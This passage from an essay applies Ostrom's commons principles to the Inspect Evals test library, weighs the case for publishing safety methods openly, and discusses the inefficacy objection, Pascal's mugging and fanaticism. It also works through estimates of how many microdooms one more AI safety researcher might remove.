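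Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, pointed out that Hardin had described a pasture with no rules. Real groups often make rules, and some have managed irrigation systems, fisheries and forests for centuries. She identified eight features that long-lasting groups tend to share.

Garrido-Merchán cites a later argument by Ostrom and Charlotte Hess that the labour of maintaining and checking shared knowledge runs out. Ostrom's work can therefore apply to tests, even though copying a test doesn't wear it out. A careless submission to Inspect Evals is like the extra cow, because the contributor gets the credit if it succeeds while everyone waiting for a review bears most of the burden. Garrido-Merchán thinks Ostrom's rules suit AI's shared resources in general, from data to computing power. The table shows how they apply to Inspect Evals.

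| Ostrom's rule | Closest match in Inspect Evals |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on what the group shares and who belongs | Listed tests must meet four requirements, and only approved people may change the library's own code |
| Rules that suit local conditions and link what people take to what they give | Anyone may use the tests without giving anything |
| Those affected by the rules can help change them | Contributors endorsed the deadlines for replies, and users can suggest changes |
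| Monitors who belong to the group or answer to it | Maintainers review code, and users upload logs of faults |
| Penalties that fit the offence | Most quality problems lead only to a note for users, but a security problem blocks a listing |
| Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes | A contributor can appeal against a block by posting a one-word command |
| Outside authorities accept the group's right to organise | The UK government helped start the project and paid for its upkeep |
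| Large systems consist of smaller groups | Contributors run their own repositories, and a central register lists them |

The comparison is weakest in the second row. Free riding is easy because Inspect Evals can't make a company repair a test it has downloaded, whereas a village can require farmers who take water to help dig the ditch, and can cut off those who refuse. The project also depends on a few funders, which makes it more like a free public service than a self-governing village.

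Ostrom's rules describe what lasting groups had in common, but a project that follows them all can still close when a grant ends. By the version of Inspect Evals that restricted code changes, Generality Labs, another London nonprofit, had replaced Arcadia as the maintainer. Someone who wants the library to last may do more by paying a maintainer for three months than by improving its rules.

### Why publish safety methods openly?

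Much of the case for open publication is that it avoids duplicated work like that of the ten firms that kept their research secret. AISI says almost every team that tests AI seriously has had to build its own systems for running untrusted code and recording what models do. So in June 2026 it published guidance on how its own systems work, including the code where it could.

Openness also lets strangers find mistakes. Qin and Tong could examine 124 tests because the whole library was public. Abbas and colleagues warn that an error in a shared test can mislead everyone who uses it. But many users also have a chance to notice the error, while a company that tests its models in private may never learn that its test is broken.

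EleutherAI makes a more political argument, that the companies developing AI for profit shouldn't be the only ones able to study it or decide its future. With access, independent researchers can check a company's claims and ask questions the company has no reason to ask. Publication also matters for adoption, because the third firm in the earlier example can't adopt a safety method that its competitors keep secret.

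Tests are harder to share in full, because a model may have seen public questions and answers in training, and a high score then proves little. Researchers can publish the code and keep the questions private, but each group restricts access in its own way, which makes it hard for Inspect Evals to get results on those tests. Abbas and colleagues propose that a trusted body hold private questions under common rules. Publishing some methods could also help people misuse AI or build stronger models.

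Abbas and colleagues would also like a shared database of trusted results, because organisations spend computing power on tests that others have already run. The EvalEval Coalition, which EleutherAI co-founded, has started something similar. Its "Every Eval Ever" project offers a standard format for test results and a growing collection of them, according to the *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026). Newcomers can contribute to the project.

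### What outsiders can't do

Even checking a test can cost more than a volunteer can afford. Contributors to Inspect Evals were supposed to run the whole test when they could, but they often spent at most $100 or used 10 to 20% of the questions. If one question in a 100-question test is faulty, a random tenth of the test has a 10% chance of including it. Training a large model costs far more, and EleutherAI says this cost is one reason a few companies dominate the field.

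Governments can give researchers access to publicly funded computers. Garrido-Merchán cites the National AI Research Resource in the United States and EuroHPC in Europe. UK AISI's guidance covers running the largest open models on supercomputers. UK AISI also leads the Alignment Project, which it says had chosen its first 60 research projects by February 2026 and had £27 million in total funding. Someone without a company's backing may need a grant or time on a public machine to run a large experiment.

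Outsiders can't examine the inner workings of the leading companies' most capable models, however much computing power they have, because the companies keep those models' internal numbers secret. Anthropic's tracing software works on popular open-weight models, meaning those whose internal numbers anyone can download. An outsider can study a weaker open model and hope the result carries over, or send questions to a private model and read its answers without seeing how it produced them.

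In August 2026 Google and AVERI, an outside auditor, published a way around part of this problem. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how AVERI tested Google's Gemini with questions that Google couldn't see, while Google kept the model's weights hidden from AVERI. Special hardware helped each side verify that the other couldn't see what it was keeping secret. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers.

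AVERI gave its findings to Google in a confidential report and published no safety score, so the public didn't learn how Google's model had done. Users of the method still have to trust Google for part of the process. But the method could give outside researchers a use for tests that would lose their value if published.

A company also has to agree to such a test. Some safety work involves changing how a company trains its next model or watching the agents it runs on its own computers. An outsider can develop a method for either and test it on an open model, but someone inside the company has to put it into practice.

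## Is a very small chance of making a difference a reason to act?

A person can agree that the world has too little safety research, and that outsiders can add to it, yet see no reason to add any herself. She might argue like this:

1. Whether an AI catastrophe happens depends on what thousands of researchers, officials and executives do.
2. The outcome will almost certainly be the same whatever she does.
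3. An act that leaves the outcome the same does nothing towards it.
4. So the danger of a catastrophe gives her no reason to contribute.

Philosophers call the argument that one person's action makes too little difference to matter the inefficacy objection, and they usually illustrate it with voting, driving or eating factory-farmed meat. Everyone in a group can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, they bring about the result they wanted to avoid. This is especially awkward for consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. They want to condemn thousands of acts that together do great harm, but they seem to have no grounds for condemning any one of them.

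### A small chance of a large effect

The British philosopher Derek Parfit rejected the idea of crediting every contributor with an equal share of the result in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* (1984). Suppose five people go on a rescue that saves 25 lives. With equal shares, each is credited with saving five. But if four people would have been enough, the fifth saved nobody by going, and she might have saved someone elsewhere.

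Parfit also thought it a mistake to ignore a chance because it is tiny. In *Correspondence* (1981), he argued that it is plausible, though mistaken, to claim that a benefit too small to notice is no benefit, but that it isn't plausible to claim that a tiny chance is no chance.

Shelly Kagan, an American philosopher, developed a detailed version of this reply in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011). A butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most customers have no effect on his orders. But a customer who doesn't know how many the butcher has sold has a 1-in-25 chance of causing an order for 25 more, so on average buying one chicken adds one chicken to the order. The size of the crate doesn't change this average, because a larger crate lowers the chance and raises the effect by the same factor.

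The same calculation works for benefits. Imagine that one of 1,000 contributions will save 1,000 lives, and nobody knows which. Each contribution then has an expected value of

1/1,000 × 1,000 = 1 life

By this calculation, a contributor has as much reason to contribute as she would have to save one person for certain, even though she is 99.9% likely to change nothing.

Customers make a difference only when the day's total is an exact multiple of 25, and then all of them do, whatever their place in the queue. If the butcher sells 67 chickens in a day, even the fiftieth customer makes no difference, because without him the next customer would have been the fiftieth. Kagan accepts that a customer who somehow knew the total would be 67 could buy a chicken without adding to the harm.

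Some harms seem to have no trigger. In an example Kagan adapts from Parfit, a thousand people each control a switch that adds a little current to a torture machine, too little for the victim to feel. Kagan argues that this description is contradictory. If no switch changed how the victim felt, he would still say he was in no pain after the thousandth. So at least one switch must make a difference he can feel. Julia Nefsky, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, disagrees, maintaining in *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), a post about her research, that in some cases a single act has no chance of making a difference.

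Parfit once thought that people should sometimes judge an act by the effects of what they all do together. In a 1988 draft, *What We Together Do*, he called this a mistake and said that nobody ever needs to appeal to those combined effects.

### Buffers

Kagan's calculation assumes that a customer has no idea how close the next order is. Mark Budolfson, in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (2018), objects that people often know more than that. He imagines a man, Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. For one purchase to add one shirt on average, it would need a 1-in-5,000 chance of triggering those 5,000 extra shirts. Given Richard's sales record, the chance is far smaller. His unsold shirts act as a buffer, absorbing the effect of any one purchase. Budolfson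 thinks meat producers have buffers too, because some meat always goes out of date and ends up as pet food or animal feed.

How much a buffer lowers the chance of making a difference depends on how reliable people's information about it is. In an election between two candidates with a million other voters, one more vote would break an exact tie. If each of the others is equally likely to vote either way, the chance of a tie is about 1 in 1,250. If each is 51% likely to vote for the leader, the chance falls to about 1 in 10⁹⁰. But nobody knows in advance that the figure is 51% rather than 50%. If polls show only that the leader will get between 480,000 and 540,000 votes, with every total equally likely, the chance of a tie is about 1 in 60,000. Budolfson grants that voters may lack reliable enough information, but he thinks people who study markets usually have it. Nye (2024) still defends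 the expected-value argument for voting and similar cases.

*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a blog post, replies instead that buffers count against group action as much as against individual action. If Richard is 3,000 sales short of his threshold, a club of 500 new customers changes nothing either. The club has no more reason to act than one customer does, so there is no conflict between what each should do and what all should do. This reply works less well when a group is far past its threshold. If a candidate wins an election by 100,000 votes, her supporters as a group had strong reason to turn out, though none of them had a real chance of deciding the result.

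People who work on AI safety sometimes know about a buffer. A campaigner might learn that a legislator gets 50 letters a month about AI and has never acted on fewer than 5,000. One more letter will then almost certainly do nothing. A researcher has no such record of how close the world is to a method that would prevent a catastrophe, so she can't dismiss her chance of making a difference as 1 in 10⁹⁰. But she also can't assume that her effect equals the average for her field. Budolfson allows that assumption only for someone who knows nothing except the average, and the researcher knows something about her own skills and about which problems have stalled.

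### Helping without making the difference

Nefsky accepts that a single act may make no difference, but denies that this makes it useless. For example, someone voting for Hillary Clinton in 2016 may think her vote does something towards getting Clinton elected without imagining that the result will depend on it, and Nefsky thinks the voter is right.

Andrea Asker sets out Nefsky's conditions in *The problem of collective impact* (2023). An act can help bring about an outcome if, at the time, the outcome might fail to happen partly because too few people act that way, and might happen partly because enough people do. Asker illustrates this with passengers on a sinking ship who bail with buckets. If infallible pumps will start just in time, bailing is superfluous, even if the passengers save the ship first. Without the pumps, each passenger can help, though no single bucketful decides whether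 the ship sinks.

By these conditions, the volunteer who writes a safety test can help as long as a catastrophe is neither certain nor impossible and work like hers might affect whether it happens. That leaves open how strong her reason to help is. Asker argues that Nefsky's theory fails by the standards Nefsky applies to other theories, one of which is that minor convenience must not outweigh the reason to help. James Fanciullo addresses this question directly in *What Is the Point of Helping*.

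The difficulty is clearest when someone has to choose between two ways of doing good. In an example from Parfit, 10,000 people each have a pint of water to put in a cart, which will divide it among 10,000 thirsty people in a desert. One more pint gives each an extra drop, too little to notice. Suppose we add a thirsty stranger beside the cart, who could have the whole pint. Under Nefsky's conditions, the donor has a reason to use the cart, but the conditions don't settle how that reason compares with her reason to help the stranger. Expected value at least offers a way to compare the two.

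### Would tiny chances justify anything?

If a tiny chance of a large benefit is a reason to act, a liar can exploit people who act on it. *Pascal's Mugging*, a 2009 dialogue by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, shows how. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a vast reward the next day. Pascal is almost sure that the mugger is lying. But if Pascal puts the chance of honesty at one in a quadrillion, the mugger can promise something worth ten quadrillion wallets, and the expected value of agreeing is then ten wallets. The mugger can always promise enough to make agreeing seem worthwhile, unless Pascal's doubts grow as fast as the promises.

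Hayden Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) argues for a view that most people find absurd: however small a probability is, some finite benefit is large enough to make that chance of it better than a modest benefit for certain. Wilkinson calls this view *fanaticism*. He considers a choice between two ways to give away $2,000. One charity will certainly save a life by distributing bednets, while the other does speculative research that has a minute chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. He admits that he finds fanaticism counterintuitive when the odds are 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. According to an online *Summary* of his paper, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who argue for giving priority to the far future, think objections to fanaticism are among the strongest against their position.

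One argument for fanaticism proceeds in small steps. Saving 10 billion people with a probability of 99.9999% seems better than saving one for certain. Cutting the probability by another millionth of itself also seems better if the number of lives grows enormously again. After about 14 million such steps, the probability of saving anyone is below one in a million. If every step was an improvement, the last gamble must be better than saving one life for certain. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to say that at some point no number of extra lives can make up for a tiny drop in probability.

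Wilkinson concedes that some readers will find that easier to accept than fanaticism, so he adds further arguments. He claims, for example, that people who reject fanaticism must let their choices depend on remote events they can't affect, including events in ancient Egypt. He also distrusts intuition about small probabilities. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million.

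Bradley Monton, another philosopher, would ignore sufficiently small probabilities. According to Wilkinson, Monton's reason is that a person lives only once. Maximising expected value works over many bets, when the wins make up for the losses, but nobody lives long enough to make a quadrillion bets like Pascal's. Wilkinson replies that this is more convincing for self-interest than for morality, because countless people make moral choices, and if enough of them take long-odds bets, some will win.

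That reply works better for bednets than for AI catastrophe. If a thousand donors each pay for nets in a different village, some will save lives and others won't, and the total will probably be close to the average. If a thousand people each lower the chance of the same catastrophe by one in a million, together they lower it by one in a thousand. Because they are all trying to prevent a single event, there is still a 99.9% chance that their work makes no difference.

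Ignoring small probabilities also has a drawback. Suppose everyone followed a rule never to act on a chance below one in a million, which would amount to the inefficacy objection with a specific threshold. If 10,000 people could each lower the risk by one in two million, none of them would act, although together they could lower it by half a percentage point.

### Are the chances in safety work that small?

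A week before the 2008 US presidential election, Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin used forecasts based on polls to estimate the chance that one vote would decide it. They put the chance at about 1 in 60 million for the average voter, and about 1 in 10 million in the states where a vote was most likely to matter. Few people would call it fanatical to vote at those odds.

Some people in AI safety count in *microdooms*, each a one-in-a-million change in the probability of existential catastrophe. Anyone whose career removed one microdoom would have about 60 times the average voter's chance of making the difference. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, removing one microdoom would save, on average, 8,000 lives. Even a career that lowered the risk by one in 10 billion would save, on average, 0.8 of a life.

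A career spent reducing AI risk takes about 80,000 hours and a vote takes perhaps one, so an hour of voting is more than 1,000 times as likely to be decisive as an hour of the career. The case for the career therefore depends on how much is at stake.

The eighteenth-century naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon also wanted to ignore small probabilities, and set the threshold at 1 in 10,000. That would rule out both a one-microdoom career and voting. A threshold low enough to allow the average American's vote would also allow the career. So if one person can remove a microdoom, that probability is not small enough to raise the problem of Pascal's mugging.

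The problem with very small chances can return in two ways. The first is through guesswork. Gelman and his colleagues had polls and past elections to work from, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes that people prevented. If someone picks one in a million only because it sounds small, the true figure could be thousands of times smaller. The second is through counting people who might live in the far future. With 10³⁰ possible future lives at stake, a chance of 1 in 10²⁵ would be worth 100,000 lives, and almost any project that might conceivably reduce AI risk would beat almost any ordinary good deed. Someone who counts only people alive today, and has grounds for a figure near one in a million, doesn't have to accept that conclusion.

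### If the outcome is already settled

Making AI safe may be so easy that developers will manage without one more person's help, or so hard that everyone will fail even with it. If someone knows that the outcome is settled, Kagan's argument gives them no reason to act. Nefsky's argument doesn't either, because there is nothing left to help with.

A person deciding whether to contribute doesn't know whether the outcome is already settled. Suppose she thinks there is a 99% chance that it is, and that in the remaining 1% her work would lower the risk by one in 10,000. Her chance of making the difference is then 0.01 × 1/10,000, or one in a million. If someone gives her an estimate of one in a million, she should ask whether it already includes the chance that the outcome is settled.

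She also needs separate evidence on whether effort would lower the risk, because a forecast only estimates how likely a catastrophe is. An expert may put the chance at 10% without thinking that anyone can change it. Similarly, she may think a coin under a cup is 50% likely to be heads, but it has already landed and she can't change it.

Another reply is that people with similar information and values tend to reach similar conclusions, so if she decides to contribute, others like her probably will too. If 1,000 people think as she does, and a campaign needs 500 more supporters to succeed, she could treat her choice as a choice for all 1,000. Some people extend the argument to her counterparts in other worlds where the outcome is still open, so that it would apply even if the outcome here were settled.

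Philosophers disagree about whether such correlations count. Evidential decision theorists count them, because they recommend the act that would be the best news about how things will go. Causal decision theorists count only what an act brings about, and her decision doesn't make anyone else decide the same way. Even if the correlation counts, the time spent grows along with the benefits. If 1,000 people each spend 200 hours on the campaign, its success has to be worth 200,000 hours of their time. Thinking as a group can get people past a threshold that none of them could cross alone, but the project is still a bad one if success isn't worth that much time.

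### Reasons that don't depend on the odds

Someone who rejects this arithmetic may still think she ought to do her fair share. On this view, if people together have a duty to prevent a disaster, it is unfair for her to leave the work to others, even if her contribution would make no noticeable difference. Her share might be modest. If 1% of GDP, the figure in some versions of Charles Jones's model, were the right amount to spend, and everyone owed the same fraction of their income, a person who earned $60,000 would owe $600 a year. Most other people are giving nothing, but fairness alone doesn't require her to make up for that by giving up her career.

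Duties not to take part in wrongdoing can be stricter. Budolfson points out that joining a group assault violates the victim's rights even if the victim would have suffered just as much without the extra attacker. An employee who believes her company is endangering everyone could refuse to work on its models for a similar reason, though the company would carry on without her. This argument gives a stronger reason to refuse to do harm than to volunteer to prevent it, since a person who never goes into safety research hasn't taken part in any wrongdoing by staying out. It also may not apply to the company's customers. Budolfson doubts that buying a product makes someone complicit when one purchase is too small to benefit the firm.

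To illustrate integrity, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but could get a job developing them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. A utilitarian, who wants the most good overall, seems to have to tell George to accept. Williams objected that this reasoning treats George's deepest commitments as one more item in the calculation. A person with a similar commitment to preventing an AI catastrophe may have reason to act on it without first working out her odds of making a difference, though such a commitment can also keep someone loyal to work that does no good.

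Nefsky doubts that appeals to fairness or duty can avoid the inefficacy objection. If the ship's pumps are certain to start in time, it is hard to see why fairness would require anyone to pick up a bucket. She thinks people have what Immanuel Kant called an *imperfect duty*, which they meet by doing enough over time rather than by acting at every opportunity. The volunteer could meet it by giving only some of her evenings to safety work, provided the work has some prospect of helping.

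## How much risk could one more researcher remove?

Several people have tried to calculate how many microdooms one person's career can remove, and their answers range from about 0.01 to nearly 300.

### Why each extra person adds less

Suppose making AI safe could take 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 years of one person's work, all equally likely. Raising the total effort from 100 years to 1,000 then adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, and so does raising it from 1,000 to 10,000. But the first increase takes 900 years of work and the second takes 9,000, so each year of work in the second adds a tenth as much to the chance of success.

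Cotton-Barratt generalised this in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. When people are very unsure how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total effort. One more unit of work then raises that chance by an amount proportional to 1/x, where x is the total effort put in by the time people need a solution. A newcomer's effect therefore depends on how large the field becomes as well as how large it is today.

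It also depends on when dangerous AI arrives. If it comes early, fewer people will have had time to work on the problem, and each of them counts for more. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues to compare AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving 20 to 70 years away. The middle answers were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely, that current work would be 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that the later problem would receive ten times as much work in all:

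0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

So a unit of work aimed at early arrival was worth about three times as much as one aimed at later arrival. But the colleagues disagreed so widely that combining their lowest answers gives a ratio of 0.12, and combining their highest gives 153. In a second model, where work today attracts more workers later, work aimed at later arrival was worth slightly more. Cotton-Barratt called the models crude and was hesitant to take their results at face value.

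He and a colleague also built an online calculator to estimate how much risk a single career would remove. The user enters three guesses: the risk that will remain after all the safety work people are likely to do, the eventual size of the field, and the share of the remaining risk that a field twice as large would remove. With a 10% risk, 5,000 people and a share of one tenth, doubling the field would remove one percentage point, and by the logarithmic rule one more person would remove about 2.9 microdooms. Its makers expected answers to be right to within a few orders of magnitude. If "a few" means three, the true figure in this example could be anywhere from 0.003 to 2,900 microdooms.

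Returns don't always diminish. If a project needs a team of ten, the tenth person may add more than the first nine did. The logarithmic rule describes what to expect from a field as a whole when nobody knows much about the problem, and it can be badly wrong about a particular job.

### One more person in a field of 350

A simple model from 2023 applies the logarithmic rule to a field of 350 people. It supposes that a field of 100,000 would lower the probability of existential catastrophe by 20 percentage points. The next person to join would then remove

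0.20 × ln(351 ÷ 350) ÷ ln(100,000) = 0.0000496

or just over 49 microdooms. With the 1,100 people in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the same formula gives about 16. If Todd is right that the number is now in the thousands, and it is 3,100, say, the formula gives about 6.

The size of the ideal field hardly matters, since raising it from 100,000 to 10 million people only lowers the original answer from 50 to 35 microdooms. The assumption that this field would lower the risk by 20 percentage points matters much more, and it can't hold if the risk is only 10%. If the ideal field would halve a 10% risk, one more person among 1,100 would remove about 4 microdooms. The formula also implies that the first 350 people have already lowered the risk by 10 points, which few people would accept without evidence.

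A linear version divides a risk reduction of 10 percentage points equally among the 9,650 people added as the number grows from 350 to 10,000, so each person removes about 10 microdooms, regardless of how many joined before them.

In a third version, people differ greatly in how much they achieve. The 350 have together removed 10 points, and about a tenth of them achieved about 90% of that. The average is 286 microdooms each, but the median person removed only 31, and even someone better than 90% of the field removed 269. A newcomer who knows nothing about her own ability has some reason to use the average, because she might turn out to be in the top tenth. Once she learns that she probably isn't, 286 is far too high an estimate for her.

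The 286 is also an average over people who have already joined, so it is a poor guide to what the next person would add. In the logarithmic model, the first 350 people remove an average of 291 microdooms each, but the 351st removes 50. By 1,100 people, the average has fallen to 111, and the next person removes 16. Dividing the field's total effect by its headcount therefore overstates what a newcomer adds, in this model by a factor of six or seven.

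A 2022 spreadsheet that compared the value of a safety career under different beliefs initially contained this mistake. When a reader pointed it out, the spreadsheet's maker added a correction based on how much of the field's effect would remain if the field were half the size. Suppose 80% would remain, and each person adds a small, fixed percentage less than the one before. The next person would then add about 18% of the average. If 1,000 people together removed one percentage point of risk, the average would be 10 microdooms per person, and the newcomer would remove about 1.8.

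The spreadsheet's maker still concluded that safety work looks hugely valuable unless someone is confident of several things at once, for example, that the field will have plenty of staff, that its work is very unlikely to help, and that humanity will soon die out anyway. But much of that value comes from counting the vast numbers of people who might live in the far future.

### Years of life per year of work

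An estimate from April 2026 counts years of life. Its low version puts extinction 30 years away, when the 8.3 billion people alive today would lose the last 10 of their 40 remaining years, or 83 billion years between them. The whole field has a 1% chance of lowering the risk by one percentage point, and 10,000 researchers share the credit for 20 years' work:

83 billion × 0.01 × 0.01 ÷ 10,000 ÷ 20 = about 40 years of life per year of work

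That is roughly one life saved for each year a researcher works. In the middle version, extinction is 10 years away and would cost 500 billion years of life. The field has a 50% chance of lowering the risk by 5 points, and 2,500 researchers share the credit for 5 years' work:

500 billion × 0.5 × 0.05 ÷ 2,500 ÷ 5 = 1 million years of life per year of work

At that rate, a researcher saves a life every five minutes of work. The two results differ by a factor of about 25,000, even though the same person chose the inputs for both. A third version, which counted people until the end of the universe, produced numbers too large to calculate with.

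Both results are again averages, so they overstate what one more researcher would add. They are also correct only if the 1% and 5% are percentage points. If the middle version's 5% means a twentieth of a 10% risk, the reduction is 0.5 percentage points and the result is ten times too high.

### Where the $5 million a year came from

The most detailed estimate, also from April 2026, is by a first-year university student choosing between safety research and starting a business to fund donations. The student chose inputs that were meant to be sceptical and arrived at a striking figure: one new researcher does as much good as someone who gives about $5 million a year to the best global health charities. The steps, with the arithmetic redone from the published inputs, are these:

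1. The student graduates in 2029 and expects AI to match humans at most work by about 2033, which leaves 3.6 years for a career. Beginners produce less, so the first two years count as 0.3 of an average researcher's and the rest as 0.7. That comes to 1.7 years of average work.
2. The field's total effort by then is 15,000 years of work. Adding 1.7 years is about 0.000165 of a doubling.
3. Each doubling removes 5% of the risk. With the risk at 0.75%, the career removes 0.062 microdooms.
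4. Only 30% of this counts, because somebody else might have done the rest. That leaves 0.019 microdooms.
5. A catastrophe would cost 90 billion lives. This covers the 8 billion people alive today and future generations, after allowing for other disasters and for a 50% chance that humanity would recover. The career therefore saves about 1,700 lives.
6. A good health charity saves a life for about $4,000, so the career is worth about $6.7 million.

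The published total is $13.6 million, twice the recalculated total, and the description of the method doesn't explain the difference. The student then allowed for the chance that advanced AI will soon end poverty anyway, which would make some health donations redundant. That raises the gift needed to match the career from $13.6 million to $18.4 million, or $5.1 million a year over 3.6 years. Starting from the recalculated total, the gift would be $2.5 million a year. The inputs also imply that lowering the 5% per doubling to 3% should cut the answer by two fifths, but the published answer falls by more.

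In May 2026 the student corrected a much larger mistake. The student had attributed the 0.75% to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, but one of its members pointed out that the group's 2022 estimate was 25%. The student had used Claude to find sources and had probably not checked the number. The student had also cited a January 2026 forecast that didn't exist; the real one was three years older. The student now endorses the estimate only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

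Replacing 0.75% with 25% raises the published answer from $5.1 million a year to about $170 million, and the recalculated one from $2.5 million to about $84 million. The error had made safety research look less valuable than the student's own method implied. Nobody could tell from the answer alone that one of its inputs was wrong by a factor of 33, because nobody has an independent idea of what the right answer is.

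The table puts the estimates in the same unit. Unlike the others, the student's estimate covers only 3.6 years of work and already allows for replaceability.

| Calculation | Size of the field | Microdooms removed by one person |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic model | 350 people | 50 |
| Logarithmic model | 1,100 people | 16 |
| Logarithmic model | 3,100 people | 6 |
| Linear model | 350 people | 10 |
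| Skewed model, median person | 350 people | 31 |
| Skewed model, average | 350 people | 286 |
| Years of life, low version | 10,000 people | 0.01 |
| Years of life, middle version | 2,500 people | 10 |
| Student's estimate, risk at 0.75% | 15,000 years of work | 0.02 |
| Student's estimate, risk at 25% | 15,000 years of work | 0.6 |

### The number nobody has measured

The student multiplies almost all the inputs together, so doubling any one of them roughly doubles the result. The inputs people know least about change the result most. Replacing the 0.38% chance that one panel of skilled forecasters gave for extinction by AI this century with Samotsvety's 25% raises the result 66-fold. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, instead of 90 billion, lowers it 11-fold.

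The risk removed by each doubling of effort is even less certain, because nobody has measured it. The student's 5% came from a range of 5 to 10% that someone had suggested without data in an online discussion. If the true figure is zero, so is the result. The figure could also be negative, if safety work does more to speed up dangerous AI than to control it.

It is hard to see how anyone could measure how much risk more researchers would remove. A researcher can count the papers a larger field publishes, or test whether a new method makes today's AI models behave better, but neither measures the change in the probability of an event that has never happened. Agreement between estimates doesn't help much, because they are guesses. With the risk at 25%, the student's 5% per doubling comes to 1.25 percentage points, almost exactly the 1.2 points implied by the logarithmic model of 2023.

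### Should a rough estimate count for less?

In 2011, BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, added ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each at the site's average of 3.66, so that a beer wouldn't reach the top with just three five-star reviews. That beer would have scored 3.97, while one with a hundred five-star reviews would have scored 4.88.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks estimates of how much good an action does need similar treatment. He sets out the mathematics in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). Suppose experience suggests that the value of people's actions averages 0, with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread) of 1. Experience of this kind is called a *prior*. Now somebody estimates that one particular action is worth X, but the estimate is so rough that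 its error has a standard deviation of X as well. Bayes' rule, the standard way to combine a prior with new evidence, weights each by one over the square of its standard deviation:

(0 × 1 + X × 1/X²) ÷ (1 + 1/X²) = X ÷ (X² + 1)

An estimate of 1 shrinks to 0.5, an estimate of 10 to about 0.1, and an estimate of 100 to about 0.01, so the larger estimates end up with smaller adjusted values. A more precise estimate shrinks much less. If the error on the estimate of 10 had a standard deviation of only 1, the adjusted value would be 5. Karnofsky concludes that donors should generally prefer strong evidence of a lot of good to weak evidence of far more. He doubts that anyone can usually choose the prior by formula, and relies heavily on judgement.

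Critics reply that the conclusion depends mostly on the choice of prior. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 gives an action a chance of about 1 in 10²³ of being worth 10 or more, which nearly rules out very effective actions before anyone looks at the evidence. Careers probably vary more in effectiveness than this prior assumes.

Suppose instead that a typical altruistic career saves 10 lives, give or take a factor of ten, and that a model's estimate for a safety career is 80,000 lives, or ten microdooms, give or take a factor of 100. Combining the two on a logarithmic scale with the same weights gives a middle value of about 60 lives. If altruistic careers vary by a factor of 100 rather than ten, the middle value is about 900. The averages are higher because a few careers would save a huge number of people. The average is about 500 lives if careers vary by a factor of ten and about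 180,000 if they vary by a factor of 100, which is more than the model's original estimate.

So Karnofsky's argument against a safety career is strong if huge effects are extremely rare, but weak if they are merely uncommon. He has since said that it doesn't rule out work on existential risk. He objects to projects that have little to recommend them except the size of the stakes, and a line of research has more than that if there is specific evidence that it works.

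### How much future is there to save?

Karnofsky questions the whole estimate, while the philosopher David Thorstad questions the number of lives at stake. Nick Bostrom had imagined Earth supporting a billion people at a time for another billion years, which makes 10¹⁶ future lives. With that many lives at stake, lowering the risk of extinction by one in 100 million would save 100 million lives on average.

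Thorstad (2023) points out in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that this treats the risk over the whole billion years as one quantity that people can reduce today. For humanity to have even a 1-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to be below two in a million in every century. Many of the people most worried about extinction put this century's risk at 15 to 20%. Someone working now may lower that risk, but has little influence over the risk in the ten million centuries that follow.

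*High risk, low reward* uses a simple model in which every century has the same value and the same risk of extinction. If the risk is 20% and humanity survives this century, it will last four more on average, so survival is worth five centuries, including this one. Halving the risk to 10% for this century alone is therefore worth half a century. Halving it from 2% to 1% is also worth half a century, because the smaller reduction protects a longer future. In this model, people who think the world is very dangerous have no more reason to work on preventing extinction than people who think it is fairly safe.

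Thorstad shows how much a cost estimate can depend on its assumptions, using a proposed $250 billion programme to lower the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. One earlier estimate put its cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. If the total extinction risk is 20% per century and the programme affects only this century's risk, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. He compares that with about $100 for the best global health charities.

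His objection weakens the estimates in the table much less. With 10 billion people, a century contains a trillion years of life. One microdoom is then worth five millionths of a century, or 5 million years of life. If we count only people alive today, it is worth 8,000 lives with about 40 years left in each, or 320,000 years. So a microdoom is worth more under the simple model than it is to someone who ignores future generations. The student's estimate already included a 2% risk of other disasters per generation. Raising that risk to 20% per century, with a generation every 25 years, lowers the number of lives at stake from 90 billion to about 38 billion.

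Thorstad's argument is more damaging to claims about 10³⁰ future people. The usual reply is that the risk may be high now but low later, an idea called the *time of perils*. If the risk fell to 0.01% per century after this one, surviving this century would be worth 10,000 centuries instead of five. Someone who gave such a drop a 10% chance would still value survival at about 1,000 centuries.

Bentham's Bulldog (2025) relies on this kind of reasoning in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity could ever become almost completely safe, and a 10% chance that nothing else would destroy it first. The value of preventing extinction then falls a hundredfold, which hardly matters when 10³⁰ lives are at stake. One reader objected that the case for reducing risk needs an extra assumption, that some powerful technology can remove nearly all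 the other dangers if people use it well. Many people who worry about AI don't share that assumption.

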